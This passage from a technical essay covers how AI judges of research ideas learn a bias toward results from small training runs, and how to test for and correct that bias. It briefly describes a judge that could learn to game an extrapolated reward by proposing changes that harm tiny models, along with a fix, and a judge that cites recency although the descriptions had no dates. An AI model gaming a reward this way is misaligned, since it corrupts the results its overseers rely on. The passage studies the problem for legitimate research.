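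score = w₀ + w₁·g + w₂·b

where g is the idea's gain at the target scale and b is its scale slope. A judge with no scale bias gives the same score to two ideas with equal gains at the target scale, so w₂ is zero. If w₂ is negative, the judge gives the idea with the lower slope a higher score.

The ratio of the two weights shows which scale the judge's preferences suit. As before, let D be the number of tenfold increases in compute between the proxy run and the target scale. If slopes are constant, an idea's gain after only k of those increases is g − b(D − k). A judge that predicts gains at that scale therefore has

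w₂/w₁ = −(D − k)

When D is 4, a judge that repeats the proxy results has a ratio of −4. If the fitted weights are 0.5 and −1.5, the ratio is −3, so k is 1. The judge then ranks ideas as though the team would use them at 10 times the proxy run's compute instead of 10,000 times.

The team should fit the same regression to the model's judgments from before it was trained as a judge. If the weight on slope was near zero then and is negative now, training on the reward introduced the bias. If the weight was already negative, the bias came from the model's pretraining text. This is quite possible, because most published experiments are also small.

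Noise in the large runs can make an unbiased judge look biased. When the measured gain at the target scale is noisy, an idea's gain in proxy runs gives extra information about its true gain there. Among ideas with the same measured gain, those with larger proxy gains have lower slopes, so the regression puts a negative weight on slope. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 1 for gains in proxy runs and 0.25 for slopes, and the target was four tenfold steps away. If the noise at the target scale is half as large as the true spread of gains there, a perfect judge has a ratio of about −1.3.

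Repeated large runs solve this problem. The team sets aside one run of each idea at the largest size and treats its result as the score from an imaginary judge. This judge has no scale bias, so any negative weight it receives comes from noise, and the real judge's weight must be clearly more negative to indicate scale bias. DataDecide has three complete runs of every recipe at 1 billion parameters, so one run can stand in for the judge while the other two supply the measured gains.

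Other features of an idea can be confused with its slope. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success*, almost all the trained judges favoured newer ideas among the pairs with the largest differences in performance. One began to justify its choices by calling an idea more recent, though the descriptions had no dates. How hard an idea is to code may matter more. The model that Si and colleagues trained seems to have learned to avoid complicated ideas because programs that crashed received no reward. If complicated ideas tend to have higher slopes, the regression would show a negative weight on slope for such a model even if it had learned nothing about scale. The team should therefore add length, publication date and the share of failed implementations to the regression. If adding the failure rate removes the bias, the team should change the penalty for crashes rather than use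 larger runs.

### Training twin judges

A regression can show that a judge prefers ideas with low slopes, but not that small runs caused the preference. To test whether they did, the team can train two copies of the same model on the same ideas, one with rewards from small runs and the other with rewards from larger ones. Everything else should match, including tokens per parameter, the treatment of crashes and the noise in the rewards. If the larger runs are less noisy, the team can repeat the small ones until the noise is equal.

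If each twin learns the gains at its own scale, and one scale uses ten times as much compute as the other, the twins' ratios of w₂ to w₁ should differ by 1. The twins should also disagree mostly about pairs with very different slopes. If they have the same preferences, either run size did not matter over this range or the twins did not learn enough from the runs to show its effect.

A tenfold difference in compute may be too small to show much. With the spread of slopes used above, only about 8% of pairs change order over a tenfold increase, and about 15% over a hundredfold increase. Two judges trained the same way could easily disagree about that many pairs by chance. The team therefore needs at least two judges for each size, trained from different random seeds, and should check that judges trained on different sizes disagree more than judges trained on the same size.

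The test takes much less compute if the second set of runs is smaller than the first rather than larger. The 480 runs at 100 million parameters described earlier took 8,572 chip-hours. Runs with ten times the compute, at about 316 million parameters, would take about 86,000 chip-hours, while runs with a tenth of the compute, at about 32 million parameters, would take about 860. A team with a trained judge can therefore use little extra compute to train an otherwise identical judge on smaller runs and check whether it favours ideas with lower slopes more than the first judge does. The smaller models need especially careful tuning, or the second judge will learn from bad settings as well as from scale.

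### Naming the target scale in the prompt

A judge that has learned which ideas win in small runs may still be able to predict which would win in large ones. The team can test this by asking it to compare the same crossover pair twice, naming a different amount of compute each time. Ideas A and B from the first section are a suitable pair, because A is better at 10¹⁸ operations and B is better at 10²².

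| Choice at 10¹⁸ operations | Choice at 10²² operations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | The judge takes scale into account correctly |
| A | A | It follows the proxy results whatever the prompt says |
| B | B | It follows a general preference or B's reputation |
| B | A | It has the effect of scale backwards |

The prompt should give the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the amount of text available, because compute alone does not always determine the right answer. Mohri and colleagues estimate that a standard web filter can harm a large model when little text is available, but still helps today's largest runs, which can draw on the whole web. A judge should drop the filter in the first case and keep it in the second.

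The test also needs pairs of ideas whose ranking is the same at small and large scale. Otherwise a judge could pass by changing its answer whenever the prompt mentions a large model.

These prompts help answer an objection to the worry about scale bias. Sutton's essay on the bitter lesson and the scaling-law papers are already in language models' training text, so a judge might discount small-scale results without being taught to.

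Published results give some reason to doubt this. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, leading models of the time did no better than guessing at comparing research ideas, even when given relevant papers. Training on past outcomes raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 51.9% to 77%. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, GPT-5 scored 61.1% without extra training. It did slightly worse on the pairs with the widest performance gaps (56.0%) than on those with the narrowest (61.9%), which suggests that its errors weren't limited to close calls. The models without training on outcomes had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about what works in machine learning, but they couldn't reliably apply it to a particular pair of ideas.

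The objection is stronger for newer models. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models released since GPT-4 Turbo to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that noise allows. But every experiment was small, so the results do not show whether the models can predict the effect of scale.

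A model that starts with good judgment about scale may lose it in training. When the reward comes from runs of one size, training favours answers that match those runs, even where they conflict with what the model has read. Running the regression before and after training measures this effect. If the trained judge ignores scale in ordinary prompts but ranks ideas correctly when the prompt names a large target scale, it still has the knowledge, and the team can recover it by always stating the target scale.

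The judge may also have learned only to favour the idea with less built-in structure whenever the prompt names a large run. It would then answer many famous examples correctly, because people use those examples to illustrate the bitter lesson. It would fail on the web filter example with plenty of text, and it would struggle with Lion and Adam-mini, which both simplify AdamW but scaled differently. A fair set of prompts should contain as many cases where this rule gives the wrong answer as cases where it gives the right one.

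### What can defeat the test

The most serious limit is the lack of results at the largest scales. DataDecide's largest runs used about 1/14 of the first section's target scale of 10²² operations, and about 1/700,000 of the operations used in the largest training runs so far. A judge that passes a test with 1-billion-parameter models as the target may still have a bias that matters at 100 billion parameters.

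More proxy runs cannot close this gap. König and colleagues argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that only larger runs can show whether a result carries over, and this applies to the test as much as to the judge. A slope fitted to three small sizes only predicts the result at the target scale, so if the team uses it to decide which answer is right, the test can contain the same mistake as the judge. Some abilities also appear only above a certain size, and König and colleagues point out that smaller models cannot be used to study them at all.

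Public information about large models is an unreliable guide to which ideas work at scale, as König and colleagues explain. Most new models may use a certain optimizer, for example, but they also differ from older ones in many other ways. Developers have increasingly chosen training data that resembles the benchmarks, so a new architecture can be credited with gains that came from better data. König and colleagues are more hopeful about theory that explains when small results should transfer, and about open projects such as Marin that document how they train their models.

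AI companies may already have better evidence. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks them to publish how much compute each year's new training methods save over the previous year's, both at the new, larger scale and at the previous year's scale. In Davidson's invented example, the 2026 methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3 at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and 2.5 at 10²⁵. Real figures would show whether the year's changes as a whole help more at larger scale. They could not serve as test pairs for a judge, because each figure combines all the changes.

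The test is also less reliable when there are few crossover pairs. DataDecide has at most about 60 apparent crossover pairs between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, and the stricter rule would leave fewer. With so few, a judge that is right on only 40% of them could easily pass, so a passed test is less informative than a failed one. The team could compare sizes that are further apart, which should give more crossover pairs, but the smallest models are also the noisiest and the hardest to tune. The team could also add well-known crossovers from the literature, but that brings back the risk that the judge has read the answers.

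### Why a high TasteVal score leaves the question open

A team might hope to skip these tests if its judge does well on an established benchmark. TasteVal is the most relevant because it scores models by the results of the experiments they choose, not by anyone's opinion of those experiments.

But the final score comes from a model trained within the limit of 40 hours on one H100, so a strong scale bias would not lower a researcher's score. A biased researcher might even score higher than an unbiased one, because it would favour ideas that work in small runs.

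In an example task that Jaffe and Sherburn published but did not use in the benchmark, the researcher selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a 33.5-million-parameter model on the selection, and the score is the model's loss on filtered, high-quality text. One run takes about 10¹⁷ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the 10²² used earlier as a target scale. With so little training, the best strategy is probably to select the cleanest tenth of the pool. A team training a large model on the same languages would need much more of the text, especially in Zulu, which has only 12 million tokens, so strict filtering could make the model worse. A researcher could get full credit on the task by filtering well, without knowing when to filter less.

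TasteVal also covers only some of the kinds of ideas a judge might have to assess. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by how new they were. Most adjusted the settings of an existing recipe or combined published methods, a few changed the structure of a published method, and none had a component new to the literature. They found no such component in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs either. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would judge an unfamiliar idea with a steep slope.

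In one side experiment, they hid the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks, so models had to build their own measures of progress. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. A team choosing ideas for a large run is in a similar position to these models, because it cannot see how the ideas will score at that scale while it is choosing.

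When Jaffe and Sherburn use their results to forecast AI progress, they assume that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as it does on TasteVal. Under that assumption, the probability in one forecast that better research taste alone would keep AI progress accelerating rises from 51% to 88%. If AI models' choices work less well at larger scales, the TasteVal trend could overstate how quickly useful taste is improving.

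The benchmark could be extended to test this. It already has small-scale scores for submissions from 20 models and 24 human experts. Retraining a sample of these submissions with a hundred times the compute would show whether the models' submissions lose more of their advantage than the experts' do. For now, only Jaffe and Sherburn can run this experiment, because they keep the tasks private to prevent contamination.

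## Changing the reward so that it reflects large-scale results

A judge learns a scale bias from its reward, so the main remedy is to change the reward. A team can reward predictions of large-scale results, test the best ideas at larger sizes, or use a few large runs to correct the results of small ones. It can also tell the judge the scale of each result. All of these methods take more compute than one proxy run per idea, and the judge still misjudges some ideas with each of them.

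### Rewarding a fitted curve

A team can measure an idea at several amounts of compute, fit a curve, and reward the value that the curve predicts for the target scale. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such curves to language models learning to solve math problems by reinforcement learning. Their formula is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

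R is the model's pass rate on held-out problems after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is its pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half its eventual progress. B is an efficiency exponent that sets how sharply the curve rises.

On a model with 8 billion parameters, increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but moved the midpoint from 2,542 GPU-hours to 10,909. Letting the model write longer answers had almost the same effect. The table gives values from the fitted curves for the two batch sizes, assuming that both start at a pass rate of 0.30.

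| GPU-hours | Pass rate, batch size 768 | Pass rate, batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The curves cross at about 38,000 hours, so a judge rewarded on 4,000-hour runs would learn to avoid large batches. Khatri and colleagues estimated from three repeated runs that the error in a fitted ceiling is about 0.02. These two ceilings differ by more than that, but most of the changes they tested on their final recipe moved the ceiling by less than 0.02.

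One recommendation is to choose the recipe with the higher ceiling first and consider efficiency second. Rewarding the higher ceiling would mislead a team with a limited budget, because the larger batch, which has the higher ceiling, still trails by 7 points at 16,000 hours. The reward should be the predicted score at the target scale.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run closely matched its results up to 100,000 hours. The choice of formula mattered a good deal, since a power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. But the curve was tested at only twice the hours it was fitted to, while a judge may have to predict results at 10,000 times the compute of its proxy runs.

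Smooth curves also don't predict sudden failures. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 hours, when too many of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. A curve for one model also doesn't show what will happen in another. Computing the final layer at higher numerical precision made little difference to the final recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model, but it helped on a larger mixture-of-experts model.

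Other researchers who fitted similar curves are cautious about them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the same scores about equally well but gave different predictions at higher compute. Which of the two predicted better varied between training runs and benchmarks. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), only models with 20 million parameters came close enough to their ceilings for a fit, and larger ones would have needed roughly ten times more compute per run. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that its fitted ceilings remained stable when part of the data was left out, but still treats them as a supplement to long runs, not a replacement.

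Fitting a curve takes more compute in pretraining than in reinforcement learning. One reinforcement learning run can supply many points, because its score at each stage is a usable measurement. Pretraining runs usually lower the learning rate at the end, which can change how they rank, so each point on a pretraining curve needs its own completed run. In the tuning runs that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *ArchSpace*, lower learning rates led until the final stage, when a higher one overtook them.

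ArchSpace is a public platform for comparing language-model architectures at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. In its simplest setting, a contributor trains one model per budget with the baseline's settings. That takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, as much as 144 proxy runs at the smallest budget. The most thorough setting also searches over model sizes, learning rates and batch sizes. With five sizes and sixteen combinations of the other two, testing one idea would take more than 10²² operations, the target scale used in the first section. A team can therefore run the thorough version for very few ideas, and the simple version can make disguised tuning look like a real gain.

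The fitted curves predicted losses to within 0.5% at up to about ten times the largest budget used to fit them. They are less accurate for comparing two models, because the errors can go in opposite directions. For the largest test models, the prediction was 0.3% too high for one architecture and 0.5% too low for the other. Errors like these would shift the comparison by about 0.02 in loss, which is half the lead that Muon with Hyperball had over AdamW at 8 billion parameters. The errors for two versions of one architecture are probably more similar, so they would distort a comparison less. The error reached 1.7% for 1-billion-parameter models trained on far more text per parameter than the fitted runs.

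Extrapolation magnifies errors in small runs, and reinforcement learning could teach a judge that proposes ideas to exploit this by suggesting changes that harm tiny models. In the four-size example from the section on tuning, the smallest model's log loss had a weight of −½ in the prediction. An idea that raised that model's loss by 2% and changed nothing else would therefore lower the predicted loss at the next size by 1%. To prevent this, the team can withhold the reward for predicted improvement unless the idea also improves the largest model actually trained.

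### Promoting ideas up a ladder of sizes

A ladder tests many ideas in small runs and promotes only the best to the next size, as the search that found Lion did. Suppose a team has enough compute for ten runs at 1 billion parameters. By the square rule, it could divide that compute in either of these ways:

| Plan | Runs at 34 million parameters | Runs at 134 million | Runs at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
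| Small runs only | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |
| Ladder | 4,096 | 256 | 2 |

The ladder uses 40% of the compute on each of the two smaller sizes and 20% on the largest. It tests 60% fewer ideas, but the best of them should be almost as good. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 4,096 is on average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.9 for the best of 10,240. Testing fewer ideas lets the team get 256 results at an intermediate size and check two ideas at 1 billion parameters before adopting either.

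Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovered, Not Designed*, tried a ladder of increasingly large tests at Meta. Language models edited the training code of a 185-million-parameter language model in five parallel searches, each using a subset of 2% or 5% of the training text. A change advanced if it also helped on the subsets from at least two of the other four searches. It then had to pass two tests on about 10% of the text before a full run on 97 billion tokens.

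With the same total compute, the ladder produced 13 changes that raised benchmark accuracy by at least 1% in 39 full runs, while searching directly with 70 full runs produced none. Each small search had time to try 100 changes, compared with 14 for each direct search, so the ladder's proposals had been revised many more times.

This is good evidence for screening ideas on less text. But the model stayed the same size, so the experiment does not test whether gains survive in larger models. Peng and colleagues tuned the baseline at the smaller scales but not for full runs, so part of the measured gains may come from tuning. Both methods had the same untuned baseline. Even after screening, two-thirds of the changes that reached a full run missed the 1% threshold.

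Ladders can increase model size too. The system in *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) proposed 1,162 architectures and tested them at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters, with fewer runs at each larger size. Its best designs beat known ones such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine benchmarks.

A ladder cannot recover an idea that it eliminates at the smallest scale. In the earlier example, with 34 million parameters as the proxy size, structured ideas gain 2 points at that size, 0.8 at 134 million parameters and −1 at 1 billion, while general ideas gain 0, 0.6 and 1.5. If the 4,096 ideas are half of each kind and the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 2 points, about 229 of the 256 promoted ideas are structured. The chance that either of the two finalists is a general idea is about one in six. Usually, then, the large runs show at best that structured ideas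 disappoint, and they don't test any of the general ideas, which do better at that scale.

Reserving places for each kind of idea fixes much of this. If the team promotes the best 128 ideas of each kind, the chance of at least one general finalist rises to about two in three. The team has to know which kinds to separate, so it should also promote a few ideas at random in case its categories are wrong.

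### Correcting small runs with a few large ones

Large runs can also correct the rewards of ideas that nobody has tested at scale. The team picks some ideas of one kind at random, runs them at both sizes and calculates

corrected gain = average of all small results + average of (large result − small result)

The second average includes only the ideas with both proxy and target-scale results. If structured ideas gain 2 points on average in proxy runs, and those with both results do 4 points worse at the target scale than in their proxy runs, the corrected gain is −2. This correction removes the bias term, (bD)², which more proxy runs cannot reduce.

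Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference, because they usually use it to combine many machine predictions with a few expensive human labels. It is unbiased however bad the cheap results are, but it can be noisier than ignoring them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the variance of the difference between the two kinds of result, from which the condition follows. Let σ_L and σ_S be the standard deviations of large and small results across ideas, ρ the correlation between them and n the number of ideas with both. If small runs are plentiful, then

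variance of the corrected gain = (σ_L² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Lσ_S) / n

The average of the same large runs alone has a variance of σ_L²/n. If σ_L and σ_S are equal, the correction has a lower variance only when ρ is above one half. With a weaker correlation, the small results add more noise than they remove.

A coefficient can reduce the influence of weak small results. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form, which multiplies every small result by a number λ:

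corrected gain = λ × (average of all small results) + average of (large result − λ × small result)

This estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. Its variance is lowest when λ = ρσ_L/σ_S, where it equals σ_L²(1 − ρ²)/n, so the condition on ρ no longer applies. The table gives each variance as a share of the variance from large runs alone, assuming equal standard deviations.

| Correlation between small and large results | Simple correction | Correction with the best λ |
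|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% |

In practice the team has to estimate λ from the same few large runs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that, for results that follow a bell curve, an estimated λ beats large runs alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.35 for ten large runs. Estimating λ and the gain from the same runs can also make the result look more precise than it is. Splitting the runs into halves avoids this but raises the threshold for ten runs to 0.58, which is higher than the simple correction's threshold of 0.5. A team with only ten large runs may therefore do better to fix λ in advance.

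Repeating proxy runs helps here, although it does not reduce the bias by itself. In the earlier example, with slopes unrelated to proxy gains, the ideas' true gains at the two scales had a correlation of 0.71. If each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the gains measured from single runs at each scale have a correlation of only 0.41. Averaging sixteen proxy runs of each idea raises this to 0.56.

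Each kind of idea needs its own correction, because a single correction would add the same amount to every reward and leave the ranking unchanged. With six kinds of idea and ten large runs for each, the team needs 60 large runs. The ideas for those runs also have to be chosen at random within each kind. If the team runs only the judge's favourites, some will have been favoured because of lucky proxy runs, and their decline at scale will look like a property of the whole kind.

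In their August 2026 paper on research agents, Yang and colleagues replaced most real experiments with a language model's predictions and corrected those predictions during training. They still ran real experiments on the proposals in about 10% of the groups. They used the results to fit a function that converts predicted scores into real ones, and refitted it at every step. They also gave real results more weight when the predictions were less reliable.

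Training a 9-billion-parameter agent took 349 GPU-hours instead of 1,174. On held-out machine-learning competitions, the agent's average leaderboard percentile was 21.6, compared with 18.8 for an agent trained entirely on real results and 16.8 for one trained on a mix of real and predicted scores without correction.

This method corrects the errors of a model that predicts experiments, and the real experiments were not larger than the ones it predicted. A team could apply the same method to small and large runs, but the fitted function can only stretch or compress the scores, so it cannot reverse their order. Yang and colleagues assume in their proof that the bias preserves the order of the true scores. The method could therefore correct gains that shrink in proportion, but not crossover pairs. In the earlier example, structured ideas score 2 in proxy runs and −2 at the target scale, while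 general ideas score 0 and 2. Given equal numbers of each, the best-fitting function that keeps the order would give both kinds a score of 0. The judge would no longer learn the wrong preference from proxy runs, but it could learn the right one only from the large runs. Fitting a separate function for each kind of idea would solve this.

### Giving the judge the scale as an input

The corrections described so far suit one target scale, so a team that moves to a larger one has to repeat them. A judge that takes scale as an input can work for several scales. Each training example would contain an idea, the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the amount of text available, and the judge would learn to predict the gain measured under those conditions. The team would then enter the conditions of its planned run to predict the gain there.

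Simple formulas show that scale can be a useful input, though they describe training settings rather than written ideas. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how many attempts a language model should make at each problem before reinforcement learning updates it. With few attempts, the model improved quickly and then plateaued, so the best number of attempts rose with the compute budget. A judge trained at one budget would learn a fixed number, but one that received the budget as an input could learn how the best number changes with it. The best number eventually levelled off, and in one set of experiments 2,048 attempts did no better than 512. A judge trained only on smaller budgets would have kept recommending more attempts as the budget grew.

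Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, included model size in their formula. In their experiments, the logarithm of the error rate fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the steepness of the line was

k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, and K and N₀ are fitted constants. Larger models learned more efficiently, but this advantage levelled off. The formula, fitted to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, accurately predicted the learning efficiency of a 72-billion-parameter model. That model is little more than twice the size of the largest one fitted, so this is a short extrapolation too. With the same small amount of compute, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps.

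Unlike a curve fitted to each idea separately, a scale-conditioned judge can learn from many ideas at once. Extending a line from runs at two sizes to the target scale gave a prediction with 25 times the variance of one result. Averaging such predictions across 100 ideas of the same kind reduces the variance to a quarter of one result's. The judge can therefore learn how results for a kind of idea usually change with scale, even if no single idea's slope is clear. It will still be wrong if the true relation bends beyond the sizes in the training data.

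If a ladder supplies the training data, every large run comes from an idea that did well in a small one, so the judge could learn that ideas generally do well at large scale. To prevent this, some ideas that did badly in small runs need large runs too. The team should also hold out the largest size during training, to check whether the judge can predict results at sizes beyond those it has learned from.

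An agent's notes should also include the scale at which each finding held, so that the agent rechecks old choices, such as the one about mixup, when the model grows. ArchSpace asks contributors to publish their settings, training logs and failed trials along with each result. Peng and colleagues' system keeps a shared record of how each change did on every dataset, including the failures, and adds a summary to the prompts for new proposals. Unlike a list of winning ideas, records like these can later be used to train a scale-conditioned judge.

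### Which reward to choose

The choice depends mainly on how many runs a team can do above the proxy size and on what the team wants the judge to compare.

| Situation | Suitable reward | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The target needs up to about ten times the proxy run's compute | Proxy runs alone | Close calls may change order |
| The model stays the same and only training gets longer, as in reinforcement learning | The value of a fitted curve at the target | Sudden instability, or a curve of the wrong shape |
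| Many varied ideas, with compute for a few large runs | A ladder with reserved and random places | Good ideas can still lose on the first rung |
| A few recognisable kinds of idea, with ten or more large runs for each | Proxy results corrected separately for each kind | Unusual ideas get the wrong correction |
| Several target scales, or ideas such as data filters that depend on the amount of text | A judge that takes scale and the amount of text as inputs | The trend may bend beyond the largest run |

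Teams can combine these methods. A ladder with some random promotions produces the paired results needed for a correction, and the same results can train a scale-conditioned judge. A team that lacks the compute for anything larger than its proxy runs can add smaller, carefully tuned runs, which give the judge some information about slopes.

Proxy runs alone are often good enough. With the spread of slopes used earlier, only about 8% of pairs change order over a tenfold increase in compute. Over larger increases, proxy runs work best when the judge compares changes to individual transformer components, whose compute-equivalent gains seem mostly constant. The comparison still needs a well-tuned baseline and should use compute-equivalent gain, not loss. A reward from small runs is also acceptable if the judge only draws up a shortlist and the team tests every choice at a larger size before adopting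 it, although the judge may leave good ideas off the list.

A reward based on small runs is a poor choice for judging ideas about filtering scarce text, comparing mixtures of experts with dense models, or reinforcement learning recipes that start slowly. Researchers have measured gains that change substantially with scale in all three areas, so even a modest number of larger runs would improve the judge more than thousands of additional small ones.
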